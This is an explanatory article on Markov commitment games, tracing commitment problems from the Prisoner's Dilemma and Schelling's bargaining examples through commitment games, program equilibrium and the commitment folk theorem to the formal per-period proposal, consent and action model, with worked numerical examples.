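# Markov commitment games: agents that bind themselves to future plans

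## Games over time and promises that lack credibility

A Markov commitment game is a mathematical model of agents who can bind themselves, step by step, to what they will do next. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. An agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, all agents see the proposals, and the proposals become binding only if everyone agrees. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) defined the model to address an old problem in which agents often fail to cooperate, even though cooperation would leave them all better off, because they cannot rely on each other's promises.

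### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of that problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which game theorists call cooperating (C), or confess and incriminate the other, which they call defecting (D). With the payoffs that Zhu and colleagues use, the game looks like this, Row's payoff first in each cell:

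| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

One can read the numbers as years in prison. If Column cooperates, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Either way, Row gets one unit more by defecting, and so does Column. So both defect and get −2 each, though they would each get −1 if both cooperated.

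If the prisoners can talk beforehand, Row can promise to cooperate. Column will still defect, because defecting brings 0 instead of −1 if Column believes the promise, and −2 instead of −3 if Column doesn't. Row is also still as tempted to defect as before, because talking doesn't change the payoffs. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that better communication cannot help here because the players aren't missing any information. They lack a way to make a credible promise, one that the promiser will still want to keep when the time comes. Social scientists call this a commitment problem.

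A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because switching to C alone lowers a player's payoff from −2 to −3. No other cell qualifies, because any player who cooperates gains one unit by switching to D.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement. The two lopsided cells are bad for the cooperator but still efficient, because the lone defector would lose from any move away from them. Mutual cooperation is also efficient, and it gives each player more than alternating between the lopsided cells, which would average −1.5 each. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only inefficient cell in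 the table.

A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. The worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response is to defect too, which gives it −2. In this game the minmax value equals the equilibrium payoff. In other games it can be lower, and opponents can then punish a player by pushing its payoff below what it would get in any one-shot equilibrium.

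### Threats, repetition and the folk theorem

Once a game has several steps, Nash equilibrium turns out to be a lenient test, because it checks strategies only along the path that play actually takes. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. On paper, the threat and the payment can form a Nash equilibrium. The householder would rather lose $10 than watch, and the man, once paid, never has to act. But if the householder refused, the man would have no reason to go through with it. (He is more likely to get the money, Schelling remarked, if his eyes are bloodshot.)

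Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out equilibria that rely on promises that lack credibility. It requires the players' strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that play never gets to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Schelling's work on credible commitments with inspiring the idea.

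Under this test, two players who play a Prisoner's Dilemma twice defect in both rounds. No round follows the second, so both defect in it whatever happened in the first. First-round behaviour therefore has no effect on the second round, and both defect in the first as well. The same argument works backwards from any final round that both players know of, however distant.

This reasoning fails when there is no known final round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, and each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth −1/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 0 today and −2 in every later round, which is worth −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when γ is ½ or more (own calculation). The threat to defect forever is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium,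 so neither player gains by abandoning it alone.

This is one case of the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. Nash equilibria in these games can produce any feasible average payoffs that give every player at least its minmax value, and no others. Versions of the theorem also hold for subgame-perfect equilibrium when players discount the future but are patient enough.

The folk theorem got its name because several game theorists already believed a version of it in the 1950s, before Robert Aumann gave a precise and general proof in 1959. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows steady cooperation, permanent defection and many unequal arrangements in between, and it offers no way to choose among them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, repetition is less effective at sustaining cooperation when there are many players, they meet infrequently, the relationship is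 likely to end, the horizon is short, or players see each other's actions only after a delay. The ability to bind oneself is most useful under these conditions.

### Markov games

In a repeated game, the players face the same table of payoffs every round. Often, though, agents' actions change the situation they face later. A fishing fleet that takes too much this year, for example, finds fewer fish the next. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, allows for such changes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, credit Lloyd Shapley with introducing these games. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed them as the setting for studying computer programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another. Earlier theory had treated every other learner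 as a fixed part of the environment.

The definition needs a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a, which lists one action for each agent. A reward function rᵢ(s, a) gives agent i's payoff for that step, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses the same ingredients and adds a probability distribution for the opening state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Littman notes that γ can also be read as the chance that the game continues after the current move. On that reading, a discount factor of 0.9 means the game lasts ten rounds on average.

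A policy πᵢ is agent i's rule for acting: for each state, it fixes the probability of each action. Two quantities measure what a set of policies is worth to an agent. The value Vᵢ(s) is agent i's expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onwards when everyone follows their policies. The action value Qᵢ(s, a) is the same sum when the agents take the joint action a now and go back to their policies afterwards:

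Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Vᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the joint actions, weighted by their probabilities under the policies. Some writers, including Deng and colleagues, define Q for one agent's own action and average over what the others do. Zhu and colleagues define it for the joint action, which suits a theory of agreements because an agreement covers what every agent does.

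As an example, take the Prisoner's Dilemma as a Markov game with one state and γ = 0.9, and let both players always defect:

V = −2 + 0.9 × V, so V = −20.
Q(C, C) = −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19.

One round of mutual cooperation, followed by a return to the players' earlier behaviour, is therefore worth one unit more to each player than continuing that behaviour throughout. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 0 + 0.9 × (−20) = −18, so defecting still gains that player exactly one unit (own calculation). Future payoffs add −18 to every entry of the original table, so the dilemma is unchanged.

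Markov policies depend only on the current state. If such policies form an equilibrium from every state, game theorists call them a Markov perfect equilibrium. Deng and colleagues value the concept because it involves no empty threats. They also proved that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is, in general, among the hardest problems in a class that they think is unlikely to have a fast algorithm. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a single state, so a Markov policy cannot depend on what the other player did last time. Players therefore cannot threaten to defect forever in response to a defection, and permanent defection is the only Markov perfect equilibrium.

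A second state can change that. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* describes games in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player a benefit, which is larger in a rich state than in a poor one. Suppose the benefit is 3 in the rich state and 2 in the poor one, and the next round is rich only if both players cooperate in the current one. Suppose also that both cooperate when rich and defect when poor, with γ = 0.9 again. If they start in the rich state, each player earns 2 every round, for a discounted total of 20. A player who defects gets 3 once and then nothing, because both are stuck in the poor state (own calculation). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium without promises or any memory beyond the state. Whether agents in a Markov game need commitments thus depends on how their actions change the state and how patient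 they are.

### Ways of binding oneself

When patience and circumstances are not enough to make a promise credible, agents can look for a commitment device, which is anything that makes an agent carry out what it has bound itself to do. Schelling gave the classic argument that such a device can be an advantage, even though it can only remove an agent's options or make them less rewarding. He wrote that in bargaining, the power to constrain an opponent may rest on "the power to bind oneself".

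His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is any higher. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to the buyer. The seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gets the price it wanted by making higher prices worse for itself.

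Schelling also saw how this commitment can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller may also find the third party and pay for the buyer's release, so the commitment is weaker when that person is easy to reach. Finally, the seller may have made a commitment too. Suppose the two negotiate by letter, and each signs an irrevocable offer before the other's arrives. If the buyer offers $16,000 and the seller asks for $19,000, there is no sale, though both would have gained from one.

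Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in several ways. An agent makes a unilateral commitment alone, like the house buyer's bet. A mutual commitment (their word is "multilateral") takes effect only if several parties consent, as a legal contract does. An unconditional commitment fixes what the agent will do regardless of what happens, whereas the content of a conditional commitment depends on what others do or on outside events. A "hard" commitment device removes options, as when an invading army burns its boats and can no longer retreat. A "soft" device penalizes some options without removing them.

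These differences matter a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row makes a unilateral, unconditional and hard commitment by giving up the option to defect, Column chooses between payoffs of −1 and 0 and defects. Row is left with −3, which is worse than the result with no commitment. If only Row is fined more than one unit for defecting, Row again cooperates and Column defects. The same fine on both players would lead both to cooperate, because defecting gains each of them only one unit (own calculation).

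A conditional commitment can work even if it binds only one player. If Row can commit to cooperate exactly when Column does, Column must choose between mutual cooperation, at −1 each, and mutual defection, at −2 each, and so prefers to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues observe that unilateral conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. They suspect that most conditional commitment devices in use are mutual.

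Conditional promises that parties make separately can together amount to a single unconditional agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each American state that joins promises to give its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

A model of commitment over time has to specify who may bind whom, to what, for how long and with whose consent. The agents may be able to bind only themselves, or one of them may be able to move first and leave the rest to respond. They may commit to a single action, a range of actions, or a rule for responding to the others. A commitment may last for one step or many, and in a Markov game its length affects which states the agents will be in when it ends. Requiring consent can prevent a commitment altogether. In Schelling's example, the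 buyer's bet left the seller $3,000 worse off than a price of $19,000 would have, so the seller would have refused if the bet had required the seller's agreement.

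## Commitment games: restricting one's options and answering the other's commitment

The simplest way for a player to bind itself is to give up some of its own options, which needs nobody's consent. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, modelled this as a two-stage game. The players first choose simultaneously which of their strategies to keep, from just one to all of them. Then they see what everyone has kept and play the game that remains. A player can thus remove the options that would tempt it and still keep others as a threat, which it could not do by committing to one fixed action.

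### Giving up options

Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates the model with this game:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets one unit more from B than from A, whatever Column does. Column does best by matching Row. Without commitments, both therefore play B and get 1 each. Now suppose that Row gives up B at the start and Column keeps both options. Column sees that Row can only play A and plays A too, because that gives it 2 instead of 0. Row also gets 2. If Row had kept B, both would have played B and Row would have got only 1. Neither player gains by restricting itself differently, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both players giving up A at the start is also an equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 each, because neither would gain by keeping A.

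Row gains from the sacrifice because it changes what Column wants to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would change nothing, since Column defects in any case. Both players would cooperate only if both had given up the option to defect, but each gains one unit by keeping it, whatever the other does, so both keep it and defect (own calculation). In Renou's model, however, the power to commit can lead to efficient results when players repeat the dilemma a fixed number of times.

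In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) studied games in which two players each pick a number, such as a price or a tax rate, from an interval, and each player's payoff has a single peak as its own number rises. Bade and her coauthors worked out exactly which outcomes the players can reach by narrowing their intervals beforehand. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and a shop sells 1 − 2p + q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. Its profit is p(1 − 2p + q), which is highest at p = (1 + q)/4. In the only Nash equilibrium, both charge 1/3 and earn about 0.222 each. If both charged 1/2, they would earn 0.25 each (own calculation).

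The shops can't get there by each promising to charge at least 1/2, as an earlier version of the paper, *Bilateral Commitment* by Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), explains. With both minimum prices at 1/2, each shop would prefer to charge 3/8, and only its own promise keeps it at 1/2. Either shop could therefore have earned more by setting its minimum slightly lower, because its rival's promise would still have kept the rival at 1/2. The same reasoning shows that in every outcome players can reach by restricting themselves, at least one of them plays a best reply, in the original game, to what the other does.

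Any outcome that restrictions can produce can also be produced when one player keeps a single action and the other removes everything above, or everything below, its best reply to that action, so there are few cases to check. One player in effect leads and the other follows. The two shops do best this way when one commits to a price of about 0.357 and the other replies with about 0.339. They then earn 0.223 and 0.230, so both gain, but only a little (own calculation). Bade and colleagues proved that when payoffs are smooth, the outcomes players reach by restricting themselves are almost always inefficient, except possibly where someone's action lies at the end of its original interval.

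They also found that letting players restrict themselves gradually, over several rounds, adds no new outcomes. That result depends on the interval setting, because Ishii constructed a game with five actions per player in which extra rounds make a great difference. Its only Nash equilibrium pays 1 each, and one round of restrictions, if players choose them without randomizing, raises this to 2 each at most. With four rounds, the players can climb much higher:

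| Round | Restriction | Payoffs if they stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row gives up its fifth action | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Column gives up its fourth and fifth | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Row gives up its third and fourth | 6, 5 |
| 4 | Column keeps only its first | 9, 10 |

Each restriction rules out a tempting action that would have made the other player's next restriction unsafe. At the end, each player could do better by switching to an action they gave up (Row would get 10, and Column 11), so neither is playing a best reply in the original game.

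However, more rounds don't help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players would have to give up D, and a player who does so last, or at the same moment as the other, would do better to keep it, because the other can no longer defect in response (own calculation). To cooperate safely, a player needs a conditional commitment.

### Promises that go round in circles

Conditional promises can be hard to define even when they are easy to state. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. The first shop's price must then be p₁ = p₂ − 50, and the second's must be p₂ = p₁ − 50. Together these give p₁ = p₁ − 100, which no price satisfies.

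The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem. If both players commit to doing whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. If one commits to matching the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions fits both commitments. Nigel Howard, who studied conditional commitments in 1971, avoided the contradiction with an infinite hierarchy in which players at the lowest level choose actions, players one level up choose responses to those actions, and so on. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the approach found few applications because of this complexity.

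Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep commitments that depend on the other players' actions and add a penalty. If the commitments fit no outcome, or fit several of which none is best for everyone, all players get the worst payoff in the game. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes an equilibrium. With four or more players, though, every combination of actions becomes an equilibrium, including very bad ones, because players can choose commitments that no single player can change without triggering the penalty.

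Kalai and colleagues make each player's promise depend on the other player's commitment device rather than on the action that device selects. Each player i chooses a device dᵢ from a set Dᵢ, and a response function Rᵢ(d₁, d₂) determines the action that the device selects for player i. Every pair of devices therefore leads to exactly one pair of actions, which avoids the circularity of promises that depend on each other's actions. The players choose their devices simultaneously and receive the payoffs of the resulting actions, so this is an ordinary game with devices as strategies and the usual Nash equilibria.

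For the shops, a workable advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and commit to undercutting the other's posted price by $50, both will sell at $450. A newspaper could check such advertisements and reject any that don't determine a price.

Computer programs can also serve as commitment devices. In Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses how to play. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the standard solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate.

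Such a program is brittle because it also defects against a program that behaves identically but has slightly different code. Caspar Oesterheld devised a more tolerant one. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a chance of ending the chain, so the simulation eventually stops and both programs cooperate. However, such a program will occasionally cooperate with one that always defects.

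### Lawyers, and the option to do without one

Kalai and colleagues show how devices work with a divorce settlement that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. Each spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. The table gives the resulting actions, Row's first:

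| | Flexible | Tough | No lawyer, C | No lawyer, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **Tough** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **No lawyer, C** | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **No lawyer, D** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

With the prison payoffs used earlier, a flexible lawyer earns Row −1, −2, 0 and −2 against Column's four choices. No other choice earns Row more against any of these, and against a flexible lawyer every other choice earns −2 or −3. Two flexible lawyers are therefore an equilibrium, and they cooperate even though the spouses play the game only once. If Row switches to a tough lawyer to exploit Column, Column's lawyer defects as well. But two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, because neither spouse can improve on −2 by switching alone (own calculation), so the devices make cooperation possible but don't rule out mutual defection.

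The choices without a lawyer make this set of devices voluntary, in a sense that Kalai and colleagues define exactly. For every action in the original game, a player must have a neutral device with two properties:

- *Unconditioned play*: the neutral device selects that action whatever device the other player chooses.
- *Private play*: the other player's devices respond in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices, so they can't react to which action the player has picked.

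In the table, a flexible lawyer defects against a spouse without a lawyer, whether that spouse intends to cooperate or defect. A lawyer who cooperated only with the cooperative spouse would violate private play.

Because play is private, a player who declines to commit faces a response that may be random but does not depend on the action it picks. The player can therefore choose its best reply to that response, which gives it at least its minmax value. No equilibrium of a voluntary commitment game can leave a player with less (own calculation).

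### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that voluntary devices can achieve every feasible pair of payoffs at or above that floor. Their theorem is stated in terms of correlated strategies, which are probability distributions over joint actions, such as a coin toss that chooses between two of them. A correlated strategy is individually rational if each player's expected payoff is at least that player's minmax value. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a single voluntary set of devices whose Nash equilibria produce the payoffs of every individually rational correlated strategy. The folk theorem allows the same payoffs in repeated games, but here the players meet only once and need no patience.

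A game called fight-or-relinquish shows why the theorem needs lotteries:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and it guarantees at least 2. No single outcome gives both players more than 2. In a repeated game, they could take turns winning the 10 and average 5 each. To expect 5 each in a single round, they need to randomize jointly. If each player independently fights with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is at most 3⅛ (own calculation). Kalai and colleagues cite the same maximum for program equilibrium in a closely related game, because Tennenholtz's result covers only independent randomization.

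The proof builds devices with three parts, (x, r, s):

1. *A lottery, x.* This is a list of probabilities, one for each joint action. To turn it into a draw, one divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are those probabilities and sees which piece a random number falls into. A player who doesn't want to commit enters a blank instead of a lottery.
2. *A number, r, between 0 and 1.* If both players name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part of the sum, and use what is left to draw the joint action.
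3. *A fallback action, s.* If the lotteries differ, or if either player has entered a blank, both players' fallbacks take effect.

In fight-or-relinquish, suppose x gives probability one half each to "Row fights, Column relinquishes" and the reverse. If Row's number is 0.7 and Column's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the shared number is 0.3. This is in the first half of the interval, so Row wins 10 and Column gets nothing. Column would now prefer to fight, but its device has already committed it to relinquishing.

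In equilibrium, both players name this lottery, pick r uniformly at random, and draw their fallbacks from the strategy that holds the other player to its minmax value, which here means fighting. Neither player can gain by choosing r differently, because if one number is uniformly random, the fractional part of the sum is uniformly random whatever the other number is. Changing the fallback has no effect as long as the lotteries agree. A player who names another lottery, or enters a blank, faces the other's fallback and can expect at most 2, compared with 5 from the lottery. The same reasoning applies to any individually rational lottery in any finite two-player game.

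The set is voluntary because a player can enter a blank with any fallback. That fallback then takes effect whatever the other player has chosen, and the other player's device responds only to the blank. The construction uses infinitely many devices, but a finite set is enough if all lottery probabilities are multiples of 1/n for some fixed n. With more than two players, the result holds if those who punish a defector can coordinate their punishment.

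Even when commitment is voluntary, however, a player who declines to commit can end up worse off than if no commitment devices existed. In Ishii's game with the actions A and B, the only equilibrium without commitments gives Column a payoff of 1. But if Row plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, Column can get no more than 2/3. Row can therefore threaten to play this mixture unless Column accepts a lottery that gives Column the same 2/3 on average and gives Row 2⅔. This is an equilibrium of the commitment game, and Column does worse in it than if commitment were impossible (own calculation).

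### When players know different things

The folk theorem assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. If players have private information, they can use commitments to communicate it. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and digging it up takes two people. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they can't talk, they find it two times out of three at best. Now suppose each player can choose between two commitment devices. The "stubborn" device sends its owner home. The "flexible" device sends its owner to the other player's home if that player chose the stubborn device, and to the third place if that player chose the flexible one. Each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, so they always meet in the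 right place.

These two players want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. For the general case, Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, found that conditional commitments can achieve all feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible and individually rational for each player given what it privately knows. Payoffs are incentive compatible if no player would gain by acting as if it had different private information.

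DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that players need not be limited by incentive compatibility if their devices can also truthfully reveal private information under chosen conditions. In their example, a country whose army may be weak or strong demands part of a disputed territory. Suppose it would win a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the territory's value. A rival who thinks the army is probably weak offers only 0.2. A strong country expects 0.6 from fighting, so it refuses, leading to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid (own calculation, with illustrative numbers).

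The strong country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the rival could then attack. Without such proof, a promise to give strong countries more doesn't solve the problem, because weak countries would claim to be strong. With conditional revelation, the country opens its bases only if the rival's device commits the rival to making a fair offer and leaving the weak point alone. A strong country then gets 0.7 and its rival 0.3, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 from war. If the country could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it wouldn't need the condition.

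### Which agreement, and who writes it

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the commitment folk theorem allows a great many outcomes and doesn't select one. Kalai and colleagues compare the players' problem to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The buyer and seller are unlikely to do so without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think that ordinary conversation beforehand, even if it isn't binding, would usually be enough.

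Another approach is to change the commitments so that fewer outcomes survive. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) returns to games in which players give up options, but each such step slightly lowers the player's payoff, and players can rule out any further commitments of their own. In games where the players only need to coordinate on the outcome that is best for both, that outcome becomes the only equilibrium, provided that players don't randomize when they decide on their commitments. One reason is that two players can no longer lock each other into an inferior outcome, because once one has committed to it, the other gets a higher payoff by not committing. The players reach the efficient outcome without giving up any options, because being able to do so is enough.

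Kalai and colleagues also left open where commitment devices come from, and whether someone could design them to produce only efficient or fair outcomes. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) offered a partial answer modelled on international negotiations. In each round, the players take turns announcing what they would commit to, then vote on the whole package, which binds them only if all accept. If they reject it, they begin another round, and if every round fails, they play the original game without commitments.

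In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one round is enough to reach cooperation. Suppose Row proposes to cooperate. If Column proposes to defect, Row will reject the package and both will end up with −2. Column therefore also proposes to cooperate, and both accept the package, which gives each −1 (own calculation). Xiong proved that with enough rounds the result is always efficient, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes when another player prefers one of them. Any player can veto the opening package and get what the remaining rounds would bring, so an extra round can't make anyone worse off. If the result is inefficient, an extra round makes it strictly better, and a finite game allows only finitely many such improvements.

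Efficiency here means only that no other single course of play would be better for everyone. A fight in fight-or-relinquish counts as efficient by that standard, although a lottery would give both players 5 instead of 2. The players also commit to a strategy for the entire game at once and cannot renegotiate as it unfolds. Kalai and colleagues, however, wrote that a fully developed theory should be dynamic, "with gradually increasing levels of commitments that are only partially observable".

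## The Markov commitment game defined

In a Markov commitment game, agents can make a new agreement in every period of a Markov game. In the basic version an agreement covers only the current period, so the agents see each new state before they decide whether to bind themselves again. Zhu and colleagues define the game by listing its parts, which in the notation used so far are

(N, S, P, (Mᵢ, Cᵢ, Aᵢ, rᵢ) for each agent i, γ).

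As in any Markov game, N is the set of agents, S the set of states, P the transition rule, Aᵢ agent i's set of actions, rᵢ its reward function and γ the discount factor. A Markov commitment game adds Mᵢ, the set of proposals agent i can make, and Cᵢ, the set of its possible answers to a joint proposal. Mᵢ is identical to Aᵢ because agent i proposes one of its own actions. Cᵢ contains 1 for consent and 0 for refusal.

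Rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the agents' actions. Making or refusing a proposal carries no penalty and affects the game only through the actions that follow.

### One period

Each period has three stages:

1. *Proposal.* All agents observe the state s. Each agent i then names an action mᵢ for itself, without knowing what the others will name. Together these form the joint proposal m.
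2. *Consent.* All agents see m, and each says yes or no to the whole of it. They answer simultaneously.
3. *Action.* If everyone has said yes, every agent i carries out mᵢ. If even one agent has said no, the joint proposal lapses for all of them, and each freely chooses an action from Aᵢ.

The agents then receive their rewards, the game moves to its next state, and they start again with new proposals.

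A proposal alone does not commit an agent to anything. Row can propose to cooperate, see that Column has proposed to defect, and refuse. An agent that consents commits to doing its part if everyone else consents too. This condition depends on the others' consent rather than their actions, so it can't become circular like the promises of the two shops that each undertook to undercut the other. Unanimous consent always determines exactly one joint action, and if any agent refuses, all of them remain free to act as they choose.

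### Three policies and their value

An agent makes three decisions in each period, and Zhu and colleagues give it a separate policy for each. They call the consent policy a "commitment policy". All three policies can involve chance.

| Policy | What the agent decides | What the decision may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal policy φᵢ | Which of its own actions to propose | The state |
| Consent policy ψᵢ | Whether to accept the joint proposal | The state and the joint proposal |
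| Action policy πᵢ | What to do if there is no agreement | The state |

No policy depends on earlier periods, so an agent can't retaliate for past behavior unless the state records it. The action policy also doesn't depend on the joint proposal, even though the agent has just seen it.

To work out what a set of policies is worth, one needs the probability that all agents accept a given joint proposal. Since they answer independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities of consenting. Call it g(s, m). Let Uᵢ(s) be the value to agent i of no-agreement play, which is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the joint actions a that the action policies produce. Then

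Vᵢ(s) = Σ φ(m | s) · [g(s, m) · Qᵢ(s, m) + (1 − g(s, m)) · Uᵢ(s)], summed over all joint proposals m,

where φ(m | s) is the probability that the agents' proposals add up to m. The action value Qᵢ has the same formula as in any Markov game, so it depends in turn on the values Vᵢ of the possible next states.

The value is a weighted sum of what the agent gets if the joint proposal takes effect and what it gets if there is no agreement. If the agents always refuse, the formula reduces to that of an ordinary Markov game with policies πᵢ. If they always consent, the proposal policies replace the action policies. Q is the same whether the agents take a joint action by agreement or by free choice, because the rewards and the next state don't depend on how the agents arrived at the action.

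Now take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose each agent proposes C with probability 0.8, consents to (C, C) with probability 0.9 and to nothing else, and defects when there is no agreement. Both propose C with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both then consent with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They therefore reach an agreement with probability 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.5184. Otherwise, with probability 0.4816, both defect. In a single period each agent expects

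0.5184 × (−1) + 0.4816 × (−2) = −1.4816.

If the game repeats with γ = 0.9, then V = −1.4816 + 0.9 × V, so V = −14.816. Permanent defection is worth −20 and permanent cooperation −10 (own calculation).

Neither agent is ever the lone cooperator in this example. If the agents chose between C and D independently, and each sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, one would sometimes cooperate while the other defected. The consent stage prevents those outcomes, even though the agents propose and answer independently.

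Agreements can be worth more when they also change the state. In the earlier game with a rich and a poor state, players who cooperate when rich and defect when poor get 20 each if they start rich, but nothing if they start poor. Suppose they keep these habits as their action policies, and in the poor state they also manage to agree on (C, C) with probability 0.5184 per period. Such an agreement pays each of them 1 at once (a benefit of 2 minus the cost of 1) and takes them to the rich state, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Then

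V(poor) = 0.5184 × 19 + 0.4816 × 0.9 × V(poor),

which gives about 17.4. They lose little by failing to agree almost half the time, because they can try again in the next period and need to succeed only once.

If agreement in the poor state were certain, V(poor) would be 19. But a player in the rich state could then defect and get 3 + 0.9 × 19 = 20.1, slightly more than the 20 from cooperating. The prospect of getting stuck in the poor state had kept the players cooperating in the rich state. If they were certain to leave it, they would have to make agreements in the rich state as well to keep cooperating there (own calculation).

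### An ordinary Markov game in three substeps

One can rewrite any Markov commitment game as an ordinary Markov game by splitting each period into three substeps and letting the state record how far the agents have got:

- In state s, the agents choose proposals. The next state is (s, m).
- In state (s, m), they say yes or no. Unanimous consent leads to (s, m, agreed), and any refusal leads to (s, no agreement).
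- In (s, m, agreed), whatever the agents choose has no effect, and the rewards and the odds of the next state are those of the joint action m. In (s, no agreement), the agents choose actions as in the original game.

The agents receive rewards only in the third substep. Discounting each substep by the cube root of γ, or about 0.965 if γ is 0.9, keeps the weight of the future unchanged. Rewards then arrive two substeps after the period begins, which scales all payoffs down by the same factor and doesn't change any agent's preferences. The agents have different choices in different substeps, but Deng and colleagues point out that one can assume the same set of actions in every state without loss of generality. The one-state Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game with ten states: one for proposing, four for answering, four for carrying out an agreement and one for playing without an agreement (own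 calculation).

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) had already used this technique for contracts that transfer rewards between agents. Its enlarged game has separate states for proposing a contract, accepting it, and playing with or without it, and a contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. Agents in that game negotiate once, before play begins, whereas agents in a Markov commitment game negotiate in every period.

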